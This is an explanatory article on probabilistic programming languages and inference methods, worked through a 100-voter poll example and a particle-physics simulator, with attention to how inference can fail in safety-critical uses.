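# Probabilistic programming for modelling complex systems, and its use in safety-critical AI

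## What a probabilistic program is

Probabilistic programming is a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. The programmer describes how an uncertain process could have produced some data, specifying what varies at random, what depends on what, and which results are observed. Software then infers the unobserved quantities from the real data, such as the number of infections behind a count of deaths. The approach belongs to Bayesian statistics, which gives every unknown quantity a probability distribution and revises it as data come in.

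Bayesian statisticians worked for a long time without general-purpose tools. Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) recall in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* that most of the effort went into revising the model, and that each revision often meant a painful rewrite of the accompanying algorithm. A probabilistic programming language provides general methods of inference, which is the computation of what the data imply about the unknowns, so the programmer writes only the model.

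Researchers have written programs of this kind for epidemics and particle collisions, and some now propose using them to check AI systems. They would write a world model, an explicit description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and then show that harm is unlikely enough relative to that model. This has three requirements, and meeting one is no evidence of meeting the others: the software has to compute the inference correctly, the model has to match the world, and the safety claim has to follow from the model.

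### Sampling and conditioning

Two operations set these languages apart. The first, usually written `sample`, draws a random value from a distribution that the programmer specifies. The second, `observe`, takes a distribution and a measured value, and conditions the program on that value by restricting or reweighting the possible runs to agree with it. Almost every programming language can produce random numbers, but van de Meent and colleagues point out that ordinary languages lack a way to write the second operation and the machinery to carry it out.

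Write Y for the observed values and X for the random choices that nobody observes, the latent variables. The `sample` statements fix the prior p(X), the probabilities of the latent variables before any data arrive. The `observe` statements fix the likelihood p(Y | X), the probability of the data under one particular setting of the latent variables. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probabilities after the data:

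p(X | Y) = p(Y | X) p(X) / p(Y), where p(Y) = ∫ p(Y | X) p(X) dX

Running through the program once is enough to evaluate the numerator. The denominator, p(Y), is harder to compute because it averages over every value the latent variables could have taken. If the latent variable is a string of characters hidden in a distorted image, the number of strings to sum over grows exponentially with their length. The integral has an exact solution in only a few simple models, so for most models the software has to approximate it.

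### A poll of 100 voters

Sam Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Oxford, uses an example small enough to solve by hand. A quick poll of 100 voters comes out 51 to 49 for a candidate. What is the candidate's chance of winning? In a generic notation the program is:

```
v = sample(Uniform(0, 1))        # share of the whole electorate
for answer in poll:              # 100 answers, 51 of them yes
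    observe(Bernoulli(v), answer)
return v > 0.5                   # does the candidate win?
```

The first line sets the prior, which makes every vote share v from 0 to 1 equally likely before the poll. The loop then treats each respondent as an independent draw from the electorate, using a Bernoulli distribution, which gives a yes with probability v and a no otherwise.

The prior density is 1 everywhere, and the likelihood of these particular answers is v⁵¹(1 − v)⁴⁹, with one factor per voter. The posterior is their product divided by its integral over all shares. It belongs to the Beta family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, which have two parameters a and b and a density proportional to vᵃ⁻¹(1 − v)ᵇ⁻¹. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each yes adds one to a and each no adds one to b, so the posterior is Beta(52, 50). The prior and posterior are in the same family, a property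 statisticians call conjugacy.

The remaining step is to find the probability that a draw from Beta(52, 50) exceeds one half. The 52nd smallest of 101 independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1 has this distribution. It exceeds one half when at most 51 of the numbers fall below one half, which has the same probability as at most 51 heads in 101 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of at most 50 heads is 0.5 by symmetry, and exactly 51 heads adds C(101, 51)/2¹⁰¹, or about 0.079. The total is 0.579, which agrees with Staton's answer of 0.58.

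The question was about the chance that the vote share exceeds a half, which is easy to confuse with the estimated share, 0.51. If the share in the poll stays at 51 per cent, the chance of winning rises as the poll grows, reaching about 0.74 with 1,000 voters.

The figure of 0.579 also depends on the program's assumptions. A uniform prior makes a 95 per cent landslide as plausible as a tie, which few people would believe of a real election. Someone who expected a close race and used a Beta(50, 50) prior would get 0.56. If the pollster had reached mostly one party's supporters, the independent draws in the loop would misrepresent how the sample was collected, and correct computation would not fix that error.

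Staton's own version, written in Haskell, has no `observe` statement. It draws a vote share, draws 100 votes from it, and returns the votes along with whether the candidate wins. Conditioning happens outside the program, by running it millions of times, discarding the runs that don't match the poll, and counting how many of the rest the candidate wins. Under the uniform prior, every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so a test on the total alone keeps about one run in 101. Requiring all 100 answers to match in order would give the same posterior, because the order carries no information about the share, but it would keep roughly one run in 10³¹, which makes the posterior impractical to compute this way.

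A trace is the record of all random choices made in one run of a program. A trace of Staton's version has 101 entries, a vote share such as 0.47 followed by a hundred individual votes. In the version with `observe`, the data fix the votes, so the trace contains only the share. The share is the latent variable in both versions. It determines whether the candidate wins, so the result is not another random choice.

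### Loops, recursion and an unknown number of objects

A statistician could describe the poll without a programming language by drawing a graphical model, a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows for dependence. It would have one node for the share, a hundred for the answers, and an arrow from the share to each answer. Van de Meent and colleagues begin with a small language that forbids recursion and allows only loops of a length known in advance. Every program in it compiles to a finite diagram like this one.

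They then lift the restriction. One of their shortest examples draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit, and tosses that many fair coins. Each run tosses finitely many coins, but no finite diagram can represent the program, because it would need a node for every coin that might be tossed.

The same step has more practical uses. Suppose an analyst has measurements that seem to fall into an unknown number of clusters. A fixed model needs that number up front. A program can draw it at random, create that many clusters, and use the data to infer how many there were. The posterior may favour two clusters after a handful of measurements and three after more data, with no change to the program. Many real systems pose the same problem, because the modeller doesn't start with a list of the vehicles on a road or the sources of infection in a town.

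Recursion also lets a program build structures that grow as it runs. Van de Meent and colleagues write a program that generates arithmetic formulas. It produces a digit with probability 0.4, the variable x with probability 0.3, and an operation on two smaller formulas with probability 0.3, generating each smaller formula in the same way. When conditioned on a few input-output pairs, it proposes formulas that fit them. Unlike fixed models, recursive programs can fail to terminate. Each operation here requires two more formulas, so if the probability of an operation were above one half, some runs would never stop.

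A probabilistic program can also call existing code, as an ordinary program can. In another example in the same text, the latent variable is the text of a captcha, the distorted string that a website asks visitors to type. The program picks a string at random, passes it to an existing routine that draws the distorted image, and conditions on the image that the website showed. One image was so noisy that one letter remained uncertain, and the posterior was split between "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY". This approach only required writing a program that generates similar captchas, rather than labelling a large number of them by hand and training a neural network on them.

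When the number of choices can vary, two traces of the same program may not have the same entries, so inference methods that rely on a fixed list of variables no longer apply directly. The software has to run the program repeatedly to get information about the model.

### Three things called a world model

People use the term "world model" for at least three kinds of software, and they differ in what one can ask of them.

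A simulator produces possible outcomes from given inputs. For example, a poll simulator given a vote share of 0.51 generates one poll after another. A simulator can be extremely detailed, as engineering simulators often are, and still offer no way to infer the causes of an outcome. A probabilistic program adds this ability. Without its `observe` statements, it would be a simulator, so researchers can sometimes turn an existing simulator into a probabilistic program without rewriting its scientific model.

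The third kind is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. It can be more accurate than anything written by hand, particularly where nobody knows the rules, but its assumptions are encoded in unlabelled numerical weights. An engineer who wants to know at what distance the modelled driver brakes for a pedestrian can look for the relevant line in a program, but with a network can only test how it responds to different inputs.

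That difference matters a lot for safety work. Staton reproduces a scale of world models from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others. The scale puts a "trained black-box world simulator" just one level above having no world model. Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, possibly after machine learning helped to produce them, are two levels above the simulator. Staton thinks a world model should be interpretable and that probabilistic programming languages are "one good candidate" for writing it.

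The three kinds are not cleanly separate, because a neural network can be a component of a probabilistic program. Staton's slides include work by Lew and colleagues that treats a large language model as a distribution to sample from. They asked for a continuation of "The Fed says" in which no word has more than five letters. Blocking forbidden words as they arise fails, because the model generates the beginning of a long word ("mortg") before the rule applies and then cannot continue without breaking it. Conditioning the whole run on the rule shifts probability towards early choices that can still lead to a valid ending, and one result was "it will taper, but rate hikes are still years away". The program around the network can be inspected, but the network itself remains opaque, so a system is not auditable just because it is a probabilistic program.

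### The languages

BUGS, which Spiegelhalter and colleagues described in 1995, came out of statistics. Its language is deliberately narrow and close to how statisticians write models on paper, which lets the software work out a model's whole structure in advance. Researchers in machine learning and programming languages wanted more freedom. Milch and colleagues published BLOG, a language for models with unknown objects, in 2005, and Goodman and colleagues published Church, a relative of Lisp that allows unrestricted recursion, in 2008. Anglican, Venture and WebPPL, all from around 2014, offer similar freedom.

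Two families have existed ever since. Stan (Carpenter et al., 2017) and the Python library PyMC follow BUGS in working mainly with a fixed set of unknowns. Languages in Church's line are called "universal" because, in principle, any program the host language can express may serve as a model. They include Pyro (Bingham et al., 2019), which builds on the neural-network library PyTorch, and Gen, which was developed at MIT and is embedded in the language Julia. Gen also lets users program parts of the inference themselves when the general methods are too slow.

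The universal family suits complex systems because it can express a wider range of models, but someone who has to audit a model may still prefer the narrower family, in which the set of variables is fixed. A reviewer can then list every unknown before the program runs and ask where each prior came from. If the program creates objects as it runs, the reviewer can't make this list in advance and has only the rules that generate the unknowns.

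The fixed-structure tools are also actively maintained. Stan (2026) released version 2.39 on 19 May, adding a new approximation for one common class of models, with a warning that the approximation may not work well for every likelihood. On the project's forum, *Planning the 2.40 release* (2026) proposed mid-September for the next version. PyMC (2026) released version 6.0.2 on 30 May.

As of May 2026, the latest release of Pyro on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was dated 2 June 2024. Activity seems to have moved to NumPyro, a lighter relative that runs on the numerical library JAX and had a release on 25 March 2026. Its developers describe it as under active development and warn users to expect brittleness, bugs and changes to the interface. Such warnings are common for research software, but anyone basing a safety case on NumPyro would have to take this one literally.

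## How a program is conditioned on data, and how the answer can go wrong

A probabilistic program defines a posterior but does not specify how to compute it. Most languages use a few general methods, which place different requirements on the program and give guarantees of very different strength. The poll of 100 voters is a useful test case because it has an exact answer, a 0.579 chance of winning.

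### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, which Staton used for the poll, keeps only the runs that match the data. It only needs to run the program, so it works even on code that nobody can analyse. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) prove in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that each run it keeps is an independent draw from the exact posterior, and that a matching run eventually occurs with probability 1 as long as the model gives the data a probability above zero.

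By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent, exact draws are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the model. But only one run in 101 matches the poll's total, so collecting that many draws takes nearly 1.9 million runs. Matching the exact order of the answers would take far too many runs to be practical.

Simulating the votes causes most of this waste. A better version draws only the vote share v and computes the likelihood, v⁵¹(1 − v)⁴⁹. It then keeps the run with a probability equal to that likelihood divided by its largest possible value, which occurs at v = 0.51. It always keeps a share of 0.51, keeps a share of 0.60 19 per cent of the time, and keeps a share of 0.30 about once in 14,500 tries. Overall, it keeps one run in eight, and those runs still follow the exact posterior. But this method requires an upper limit on the likelihood,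 which is often hard to find for a complicated program.

### Importance sampling and effective sample size

Importance sampling keeps every run and gives it a weight. In the simplest version, likelihood weighting, the weight W is the likelihood. As van de Meent and colleagues describe it, the software starts each run with a log weight of zero, draws from the prior at every `sample` statement, and adds the log probability of the data at every `observe` statement. It uses logarithms because likelihoods can be too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to represent. With 2,000 voters, they would be around 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

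The estimated chance of winning is the total weight of the runs in which the candidate wins, divided by the total weight of all runs. This ratio has a small bias that disappears as the number of runs grows. Its precision depends on how evenly the runs share the weight, which statisticians measure with the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ W)² / Σ W²

The effective sample size is, very roughly, the number of independent posterior draws that would be as informative as the weighted runs. It equals the number of runs if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one run has nearly all the weight. For the poll, 1,000 weighted runs have an effective sample size of about 175. Rejection sampling would keep about 10 of the same 1,000 runs if it had to match the total, and none if it had to match the order.

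The average weight is also an unbiased estimate of p(Y), the probability of the data under the whole model. For these 100 answers, it is about 1.0 × 10⁻³¹ with the uniform prior and 5.6 × 10⁻³¹ with the Beta(50, 50) prior for a close race. The poll therefore favours the close-race prior by a factor of 5.6.

The software can draw runs from any proposal distribution q(X), not only the prior, and weight each run by p(Y, X)/q(X), provided that the proposal can produce every trace that has positive posterior probability. If the proposal breaks this condition, the answer can be badly wrong without any visible sign. For example, if the proposal draws vote shares only between 0.5 and 1, the candidate wins every run and the software reports a certain victory. The effective sample size is about 190 per 1,000 runs, which is higher than with the correct proposal. It measures how unevenly the weights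 fall on the runs that occurred, so it can't show that the runs missed a region.

Weighting also scales badly with the number of unknowns. If there were ten separate electorates, each with its own unknown share and its own 51–49 poll, only runs that got all ten shares about right would have much weight. An effective sample size of 1 would require about 37 million runs.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

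Likelihood weighting fails here because every run starts afresh from the prior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead makes repeated changes to a run that already fits reasonably well. In the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, the software takes the current trace X, proposes a changed trace X′ from a distribution q(X′ | X), and accepts it with probability

min(1, [p(Y, X′) q(X | X′)] / [p(Y, X) q(X′ | X)]).

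If it rejects the change, it records the current trace again. The unknown p(Y) cancels out of the ratio, so the software only needs the joint density, which it can compute by running the program. In the poll, a chain at 0.51 that proposes 0.60 accepts with probability 0.19, while a chain at 0.60 that proposes 0.51 always accepts. (This assumes that steps in either direction are equally likely, so that the q terms cancel too.)

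The method also works for programs that create a variable number of objects. If a proposal changes the number of clusters, for example, the software reruns the program from that point, reuses old values where it can, and draws any new ones it needs. It then corrects the acceptance probability for the random choices that appeared or disappeared.

MCMC returns a long sequence of traces, each similar to the one before. The effective sample size therefore has a different formula for a chain of N draws:

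N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ ρₘ), summing over m = 1, 2, 3, …

Here ρₘ is the correlation between draws that are m steps apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation decays geometrically with m, 1,000 draws give about as much information as 53 independent ones.

If the chain can get from any part of the posterior to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle, its averages converge to the exact posterior values. This guarantee holds only in the limit, so it can't be used to work out how long the chain has to run. The figure of 18,400 draws doesn't apply here because the chain's draws are dependent.

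Small random steps are slow when there are many unknowns. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the main method in Stan, uses the slope of the log density to make long moves that still have a good chance of acceptance. It treats the current values as the position of a ball on a surface with height −log p(Y, X), so that likely values lie in the valleys. The software gives the ball a random momentum r and follows its motion in small time steps of size ε:

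1. r ← r + (ε/2) ∇ log p(Y, X)
2. X ← X + ε r
3. r ← r + (ε/2) ∇ log p(Y, X)

After a number of these steps, the algorithm accepts or rejects the final position, which corrects for the error introduced by moving in discrete steps. In the poll example, the slope is 51/v − 49/(1 − v). At v = 0.60 this is −37.5, so the ball accelerates back towards 0.51, where the slope is zero.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has stricter requirements for the program than the methods above. The unknowns have to be continuous and the density has to be differentiable, so the method can't directly infer a whole number such as the number of clusters. Stan users have to sum over such variables in the model. An `if` statement that depends on a random value can also put a jump in the density, and the slope on one side of the jump doesn't show what the density is on the other.

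### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo suits data that arrive in sequence. The software starts many runs of the program, called particles, and pauses them all at the first `observe` statement. It weights each particle by how well it predicted the observation, then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. The copies continue separately to the next observation, so the software does little further computation on runs that predicted earlier observations poorly.

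The language has to be able to pause a run partway through and copy it, and the runs should reach the same observations in the same order. The method returns a weighted set of traces and an unbiased estimate of p(Y). Its other estimates converge as the number of particles grows.

This method helps little with the poll because the program draws the vote share before the first answer. The copying step can only duplicate existing shares, so fewer distinct ones remain after each answer. The method would work better on a tracking poll, where the share drifts from day to day and each copy draws its own change.

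Lew and colleagues used this method in the language-model example that Staton reproduces, with partly written sentences as the particles. They contrast it with searching for the single most probable continuation, which can complete "The Fed says" with just the word "no". A very short ending can be more probable than any particular long one, even when long endings together have most of the probability. The most probable value under a posterior may therefore be unrepresentative of the whole distribution.

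### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The programmer or the language chooses a family of simple distributions q(X), and the software searches for the member closest to the posterior. It can't measure that distance directly, because it doesn't know the posterior, but it can use the identity

log p(Y) = E_q[log p(Y, X) − log q(X)] + KL(q ‖ p(X | Y)).

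The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. The left side doesn't depend on q, so increasing the first term on the right reduces the divergence. The software increases that term by following estimated gradients, which are much easier to get when the unknowns are continuous.

Drawing samples from the resulting formula takes little computation, which makes the method attractive for large data sets, but its guarantee is the weakest of the five. The search may stop at a local optimum, and even the best member of the family may be a poor match, in which case more computing time doesn't help. Neither problem arises in the poll. The Beta family contains the exact posterior, and a normal distribution with the posterior's mean and spread also gives a 0.579 chance of winning.

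Errors usually arise when several unknowns are related, because a common choice of family treats them as independent. If two normally distributed unknowns have a correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each a standard deviation that is only 44 per cent of the true one. A posterior that is too narrow is dangerous in a safety analysis because it leaves out unlikely but harmful outcomes.

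Most languages offer both MCMC and variational inference. According to the blog post *Anatomy of a Probabilistic Programming Framework*, Stan focuses mostly on MCMC, while Pyro has the most extensive support for variational inference.

### Programmable inference in Gen

The people who write a model often know things about the problem that general inference methods don't use. In Gen, they can use this knowledge by writing the inference as a second program alongside the model. Every random choice has a name, so this second program can fix some choices, change others, and draw proposals from a distribution the user has written. Gen computes the weights and acceptance probabilities, which are tedious to derive by hand and easy to get wrong.

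For the poll, a user might notice that the share is probably near 51 per cent and propose values from Beta(26, 25), which has the right centre but is too wide. This raises the effective sample size of 1,000 runs from about 175 to 865. In the clustering example, a general method might move one measurement at a time, and the intermediate arrangements may be so improbable that the method almost never gets through them. A user can write a move that splits a whole cluster in one step, paired with a reverse move that merges two clusters. Users can also train neural networks to make proposals, as physicists have done for particle collisions.

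Because Gen computes the weights from the densities of both the model and the proposal, a poor proposal normally slows inference without changing the answer it converges to. The exception is a proposal that leaves out part of the posterior, like the one that considered only winning vote shares. Keeping the model separate from the inference code also lets reviewers examine the model's assumptions without reading that code, though someone still has to check the inference.

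### Conditioning is not computable in general

No probabilistic programming language can condition every program on every possible dataset. Ackerman and colleagues prove this by constructing a program that is easy to run but has a posterior that no algorithm can compute.

Their program first picks a computer program from a numbered list of all computer programs, choosing number n with probability (4/5)·5⁻ⁿ. It then generates the binary digits of a number x, running the chosen program for one step per digit. The digits are fair coin tosses for as long as the chosen program keeps running. If it halts, the next digit is 0 with probability 2/3, and all later digits are fair again. Generating any given number of digits takes finite time.

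Suppose someone observes x exactly and asks how likely it is that program n was chosen. If program n never halts, x has density 1 under that choice. If it does halt, the density is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on a single digit of x. Anyone who could compute the posterior exactly could therefore tell which programs halt, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. In fact, no algorithm computes the posterior correctly on any set of x values with total probability above 5/6. In a second construction, the posterior varies smoothly with the data but is still not computable.

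Modellers can still condition programs in practice because the construction needs a continuous quantity observed to infinitely many digits with no measurement error. Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning computable models on data is possible in the situations that modellers usually face. It works for discrete data in which every possible value has positive probability, as in the poll. It also works if the data have a bounded density that the software can compute, which includes measurements blurred by independent noise with such a density. An `observe` statement usually puts a program in one of these cases, because it takes a distribution whose probabilities or densities the language can evaluate.

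Adding artificial noise to an exact observation makes the posterior computable, but no general procedure can determine how small the noise must be to keep the result within a given distance of the original answer.

A computable posterior can also take too long to compute in practice. In an example from Ackerman and colleagues, a program generates a random binary string and passes it through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Conditioning on the output means recovering the string. The program is short and uses only discrete values, so trying every string would eventually work, but cryptography relies on nobody having a fast way to reverse such functions. A language that accepts every program therefore can't guarantee a usable answer for all of them.

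### Missed modes and convergence diagnostics

A more common failure is that a chain explores one part of the posterior and never finds another. Suppose a different poll splits 80 to 20, but the pollster has lost the record of which candidate got the 80. If it is equally likely to be either candidate, the posterior for the first candidate's share has two peaks, or modes, near 0.8 and 0.2, and that candidate's chance of winning is exactly one half.

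The density at 0.5 is less than a hundred-millionth of its height at the peaks. A chain that starts near 0.8 and takes small steps will in practice never cross 0.5, so the estimated probability that the candidate wins will be close to 1. The draws will look normal, and the effective sample size can be large.

The standard defence is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them with a statistic written R̂ ("R-hat"). For long chains it is approximately

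R̂ = √(1 + B/W),

where B is the variance of the chains' averages and W is the average variance within a chain. If the chains agree, R̂ is close to 1, and analysts now often ask for a value below 1.01. With two chains stuck at each peak of the 80–20 poll, R̂ is about 8.6, an unmistakable warning. But if each of four chains lands on a peak at random, all four land on the same one an eighth of the time, and R̂ then looks perfect. Like the effective sample size, it can show that something is wrong but can't show that the chains have found everything.

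### Simulation-based calibration

With real data, nobody knows the true values that the software is trying to infer. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, get around this by testing the software on data simulated from the model itself. A single simulated data set proves little. A correct 95 per cent interval misses the truth one time in twenty, while a badly wrong posterior that is far too wide will almost always include it. The test therefore uses many data sets. Applied to the poll, it works like this:

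1. Draw a vote share from the prior.
2. Simulate 100 votes from that share.
3. Give the votes to the inference software and ask for 99 posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the original share, which gives a rank from 0 to 99.

Given the simulated votes, the original share is a draw from the correct posterior. If the software is right, the 99 draws come from the same distribution, so the original share is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among them. After 10,000 repetitions, each rank should have come up about 100 times.

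The shape of the histogram gives a clue to what has gone wrong. If the software's posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls outside the draws too often and the histogram is high at both ends. If they are too wide, the histogram bulges in the middle. A tilt means the draws are too high or too low. Correlated draws from a Markov chain also cause spikes at the ends, so Talts and colleagues keep only draws at regular intervals, which are roughly independent.

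In tests of methods already in use, Stan's automatic variational method put the slope of a simple regression line far too low, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo passed the same test. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo failed on a well-known model of coaching results in eight schools, which estimates an effect for each school and how much the schools differ. When the schools barely differ, their effects have to be almost identical, which squeezes the posterior into a narrow funnel. The chain could not easily enter this region, so its draws favoured larger differences between schools. Rewriting each effect as the overall average plus a scaled standard normal variable removed the error. Both versions define the same distribution, so a reviewer who checked only the statistical assumptions would have missed the error.

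In another test, an approximation called INLA mapped HIV prevalence in Kenya with a small bias. Talts and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for Kenya, where national prevalence is around 5.4 per cent, but unsuitable for Australia, where it is 0.1 per cent and most survey counts would be zero.

Simulation-based calibration averages over data sets drawn from the prior, so an error that affects only rare data sets barely changes the rank histogram. Those rare data sets may be the ones that matter to a safety case. With 100 draws per data set, the ranks have a resolution of about one per cent, which is far too coarse to check a one-in-a-million probability of harm. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the software has to fit the model hundreds or thousands of times before fitting any real data, although these fits can run in parallel.

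The original version would also pass software that ignores the votes and always returns draws from the uniform prior, because the true shares come from the same prior and every rank is therefore equally likely. Such software would report a 50 per cent chance of winning for any poll. Modrák, Moon and colleagues fix this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) by ranking quantities that depend on the data as well as on the unknowns. The likelihood of the simulated votes works well. With the faulty software, the true share would have a higher likelihood than about 94 per cent of the draws on average, instead of the 50 per cent expected from correct software.

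Modrák and colleagues show that, with the right choice of quantities, the test can in principle detect any mismatch between the code that simulates the data and the code that infers from them. It doesn't show which of the two is at fault, and it misses a mistake that both share. It also can't detect that the model is wrong about the world, because it uses no real data.

### Bugs in the languages

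Some errors come from the language itself. In *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems* (2018), Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues searched the development histories of Stan, Pyro and Edward, another Python library, and found 118 past fixes for bugs specific to probabilistic inference. Of these, 35 concerned wrong algorithms or inaccurate results, which are the hardest to notice because the output looks plausible. In one case the code counted the values of some variables twice.

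They then built ProbFuzz, a tool that looks for new bugs by generating small probabilistic programs. It takes a template such as a regression line, fills in random distributions and data, and translates the result into each language. It flags crashes, invalid numbers, and answers that differ clearly from those of the other systems or from an exact solution. Using four templates, Dutta and colleagues found 67 previously unknown bugs, 45 in Pyro, 16 in Edward and 6 in Stan. Developers accepted fixes for 51 of them. Most of the bugs involved mishandling array sizes or boundary values, and only five affected accuracy.

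One generated program fitted a line to data in which y was always seven times x. Pyro, Edward and BUGS all estimated the slope at about 7, but Stan estimated it at about 1. The program gave the noise level a Beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. Stan needs those limits in the variable's declaration too, but the program left them out. As a result, Stan tried values outside the range, where the density is undefined, and never converged on the right answer. Adding the limits to the declaration fixed the problem.

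It is debatable whether this was a bug. Stan had printed warnings, and its developers generally hold that when a computation goes wrong, the user should look for a problem in the model. Dutta and colleagues object that this assumes the user already has some idea of the right answer. Their objection is especially strong for safety-critical uses, where people build a model because they don't know the answer and may easily dismiss a warning that is often harmless.

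The bug counts describe software from 2018 and can't be used to judge the current versions. ProbFuzz's templates also couldn't contain open-ended loops, which are one of the main attractions of universal languages. Its accuracy check compared only the averages of the posteriors, so it would have missed a posterior with the right average but the wrong spread. *Storm*, a later work by Dutta, Zhang and colleagues, automatically reduces a program that fails a test to a smaller one that is easier to debug.

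## Inferring the causes of particle collisions from an existing simulator

The inference methods described so far assume that someone has written the model in a probabilistic programming language. But many of the most detailed scientific models are ordinary simulators that took decades to develop, and nobody wants to rewrite them. Some of the largest are in particle physics. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collisions happen millions of times per second, and each one sets off a cascade of particles that decay into others. Physicists simulate this in two stages. An event generator such as Sherpa, which has nearly a million lines of C++ code, simulates the collision and the decays using the Standard Model, the established theory of elementary particles. A second program, usually Geant4, then calculates what the detector would record.

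These programs simulate readings from their causes, but physicists want to infer the causes from the readings. They usually run the simulators forward to build enormous data sets, reduce the simulated and real data to a handful of variables, and compare the two. For a single collision, reconstruction software gives a list of probable particles with one best estimate of each momentum. A posterior over everything that happened in the collision would be much more informative, but according to Baydin, Shao and colleagues (2019), physicists had only computed one using drastically simplified models of the process and the detector. Their system, Etalumis, computes this posterior from Sherpa itself, with very few changes to Sherpa's code.

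They tested it on the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron that decays almost immediately. Physicists study tau decays partly because the Higgs boson can decay into taus. Sherpa chooses one of 38 decay channels, the sets of particles that a tau can turn into, and then draws the particles' momenta. To save computing time, they replaced Geant4 with a fast, approximate simulation of a calorimeter, the part of a detector that absorbs particles and measures their energy. The simulation divides the calorimeter into 20 × 35 × 35 cells, so each observation consists of 24,500 energy readings. Electrons and neutral pions leave most of their energy in the first layers, while charged pions penetrate deeper. Every tau decay also produces a neutrino, which escapes without leaving any energy, so the readings are often compatible with several histories.

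### Controlling a simulator through its random numbers

When a simulator's inputs are fixed, its random numbers determine everything that happens in a run. Software that supplies those numbers can therefore steer the run without containing any physics code. Sherpa already had an interface for plugging in an external random-number generator, which let Baydin, Shao and colleagues redirect all of Sherpa's requests for random numbers from one place.

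Sherpa's requests for random numbers go through a protocol called PPX to pyprob, a probabilistic programming language built on PyTorch. For each request, Sherpa sends the distribution to draw from and a label for that place in the code, then waits while pyprob chooses a value, records it and sends it back. This exchange acts as a `sample` statement. A similar exchange at the end of the run acts as an `observe` statement and lets pyprob compute the likelihood of the measured calorimeter readings. The simulator and the inference software can be written in different languages and run on different machines, so another simulator needs only a small adapter to use the same inference methods.

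Sherpa doesn't provide derivatives of its density, so pyprob can't use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or gradient-based variational inference. It uses other Markov chain Monte Carlo methods and importance sampling instead.

The labels, called addresses, are needed because the random choices inside Sherpa have no names, whereas the author of the poll program had named its one latent variable. The C++ adapter constructs a name for each choice from the call stack, the chain of functions that are active when the draw occurs. For the decay channel, the chain starts at the function that generates one event, continues through the code for hadron decays, and ends at `Decay_Table::Select` and a draw from 38 options. The three components of the tau's momentum come from three calls inside the same function, so their addresses differ only in their position in the compiled code. A counter separates repeated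 draws from the same place. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in the Quest for Physics Beyond the Standard Model* (Baydin, Heinrich and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper on the same system, reports 24,382 different addresses in about 1.6 million runs, but at most 60 without the counter.

The addresses link every part of the posterior to a specific place in the simulator. If the posterior is split between two decays, a physicist can find the function that chose between them and examine the physics it implements. For most variables, the link is less direct because Sherpa draws nearly all its random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and turns them into physical quantities later. The posterior of a raw draw may therefore mean little to a physicist. Baydin, Heinrich and colleagues had to modify the draw for the decay channel so that pyprob would treat it as a choice among 38 channels.

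Loops caused more trouble because they could make traces very long. *Improvements to Inference Compilation for Probabilistic Programming in Large-Scale Scientific Simulators* (Lezcano Casado, Baydin and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier version of the system in which traces had about 250 random choices on average but sometimes as many as 10,000. The researchers built a tool that maps address sequences back to the source code, and used it to find a rejection-sampling loop inside Sherpa. Rejected candidates fill the trace without affecting the outcome. When the researchers trained only on the last pass through the loop, the average length fell to 8.37 choices and the maximum to 42. Baydin, Heinrich and colleagues later used a simpler method, always drawing values inside such loops from Sherpa's own distribution.

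### Inference compilation

Likelihood weighting would waste almost all its runs on this problem, because a decay drawn from the prior rarely resembles the one the calorimeter recorded. Importance sampling needs a better proposal, and van de Meent and colleagues note that in practice people either design one by hand or have the software adapt it during inference. *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2016) introduced inference compilation, which trains a neural network in advance to make good proposals for any observation.

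The software generates training data from the model by replacing each `observe` statement with a `sample` statement and running the program forward. Each run produces latent choices X and simulated data Y, and the network learns to predict X from Y. For the poll, this would mean drawing a vote share, simulating 100 votes, and training the network to output a distribution for the share. If k of the votes are yes, the best possible output is Beta(k + 1, 101 − k). A perfectly trained network would therefore return the exact posterior for any result, including Beta(52, 50) for the poll with 51 yes votes.

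If φ stands for the network's weights, training minimises

L(φ) = E_p(Y)[KL(p(X | Y) ‖ q(X | Y; φ))] = E_p(X,Y)[−log q(X | Y; φ)] + constant.

The goal is to minimise the first expression, which measures how far the proposals q are from the posterior, on average over all the data that the model can generate. As in variational inference, nobody can evaluate it directly. But the divergence is the average of log p(X | Y) − log q(X | Y; φ), and the first term doesn't depend on φ, so it only adds a constant. The second term is averaged over pairs of X and Y from the joint distribution, which forward runs of the simulator provide. In effect, the network learns to give high probability to the choices that produced each simulated reading.

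The divergence here takes q and the posterior in the opposite order from the one in variational inference. It becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to something that is possible under the posterior, so training favours proposals that are too wide over ones that are too narrow. Too wide is better for importance sampling, which can't recover a region that its proposals exclude. However, the objective is an average over data generated by the model, so the training data includes few examples of observations that are rare under the model.

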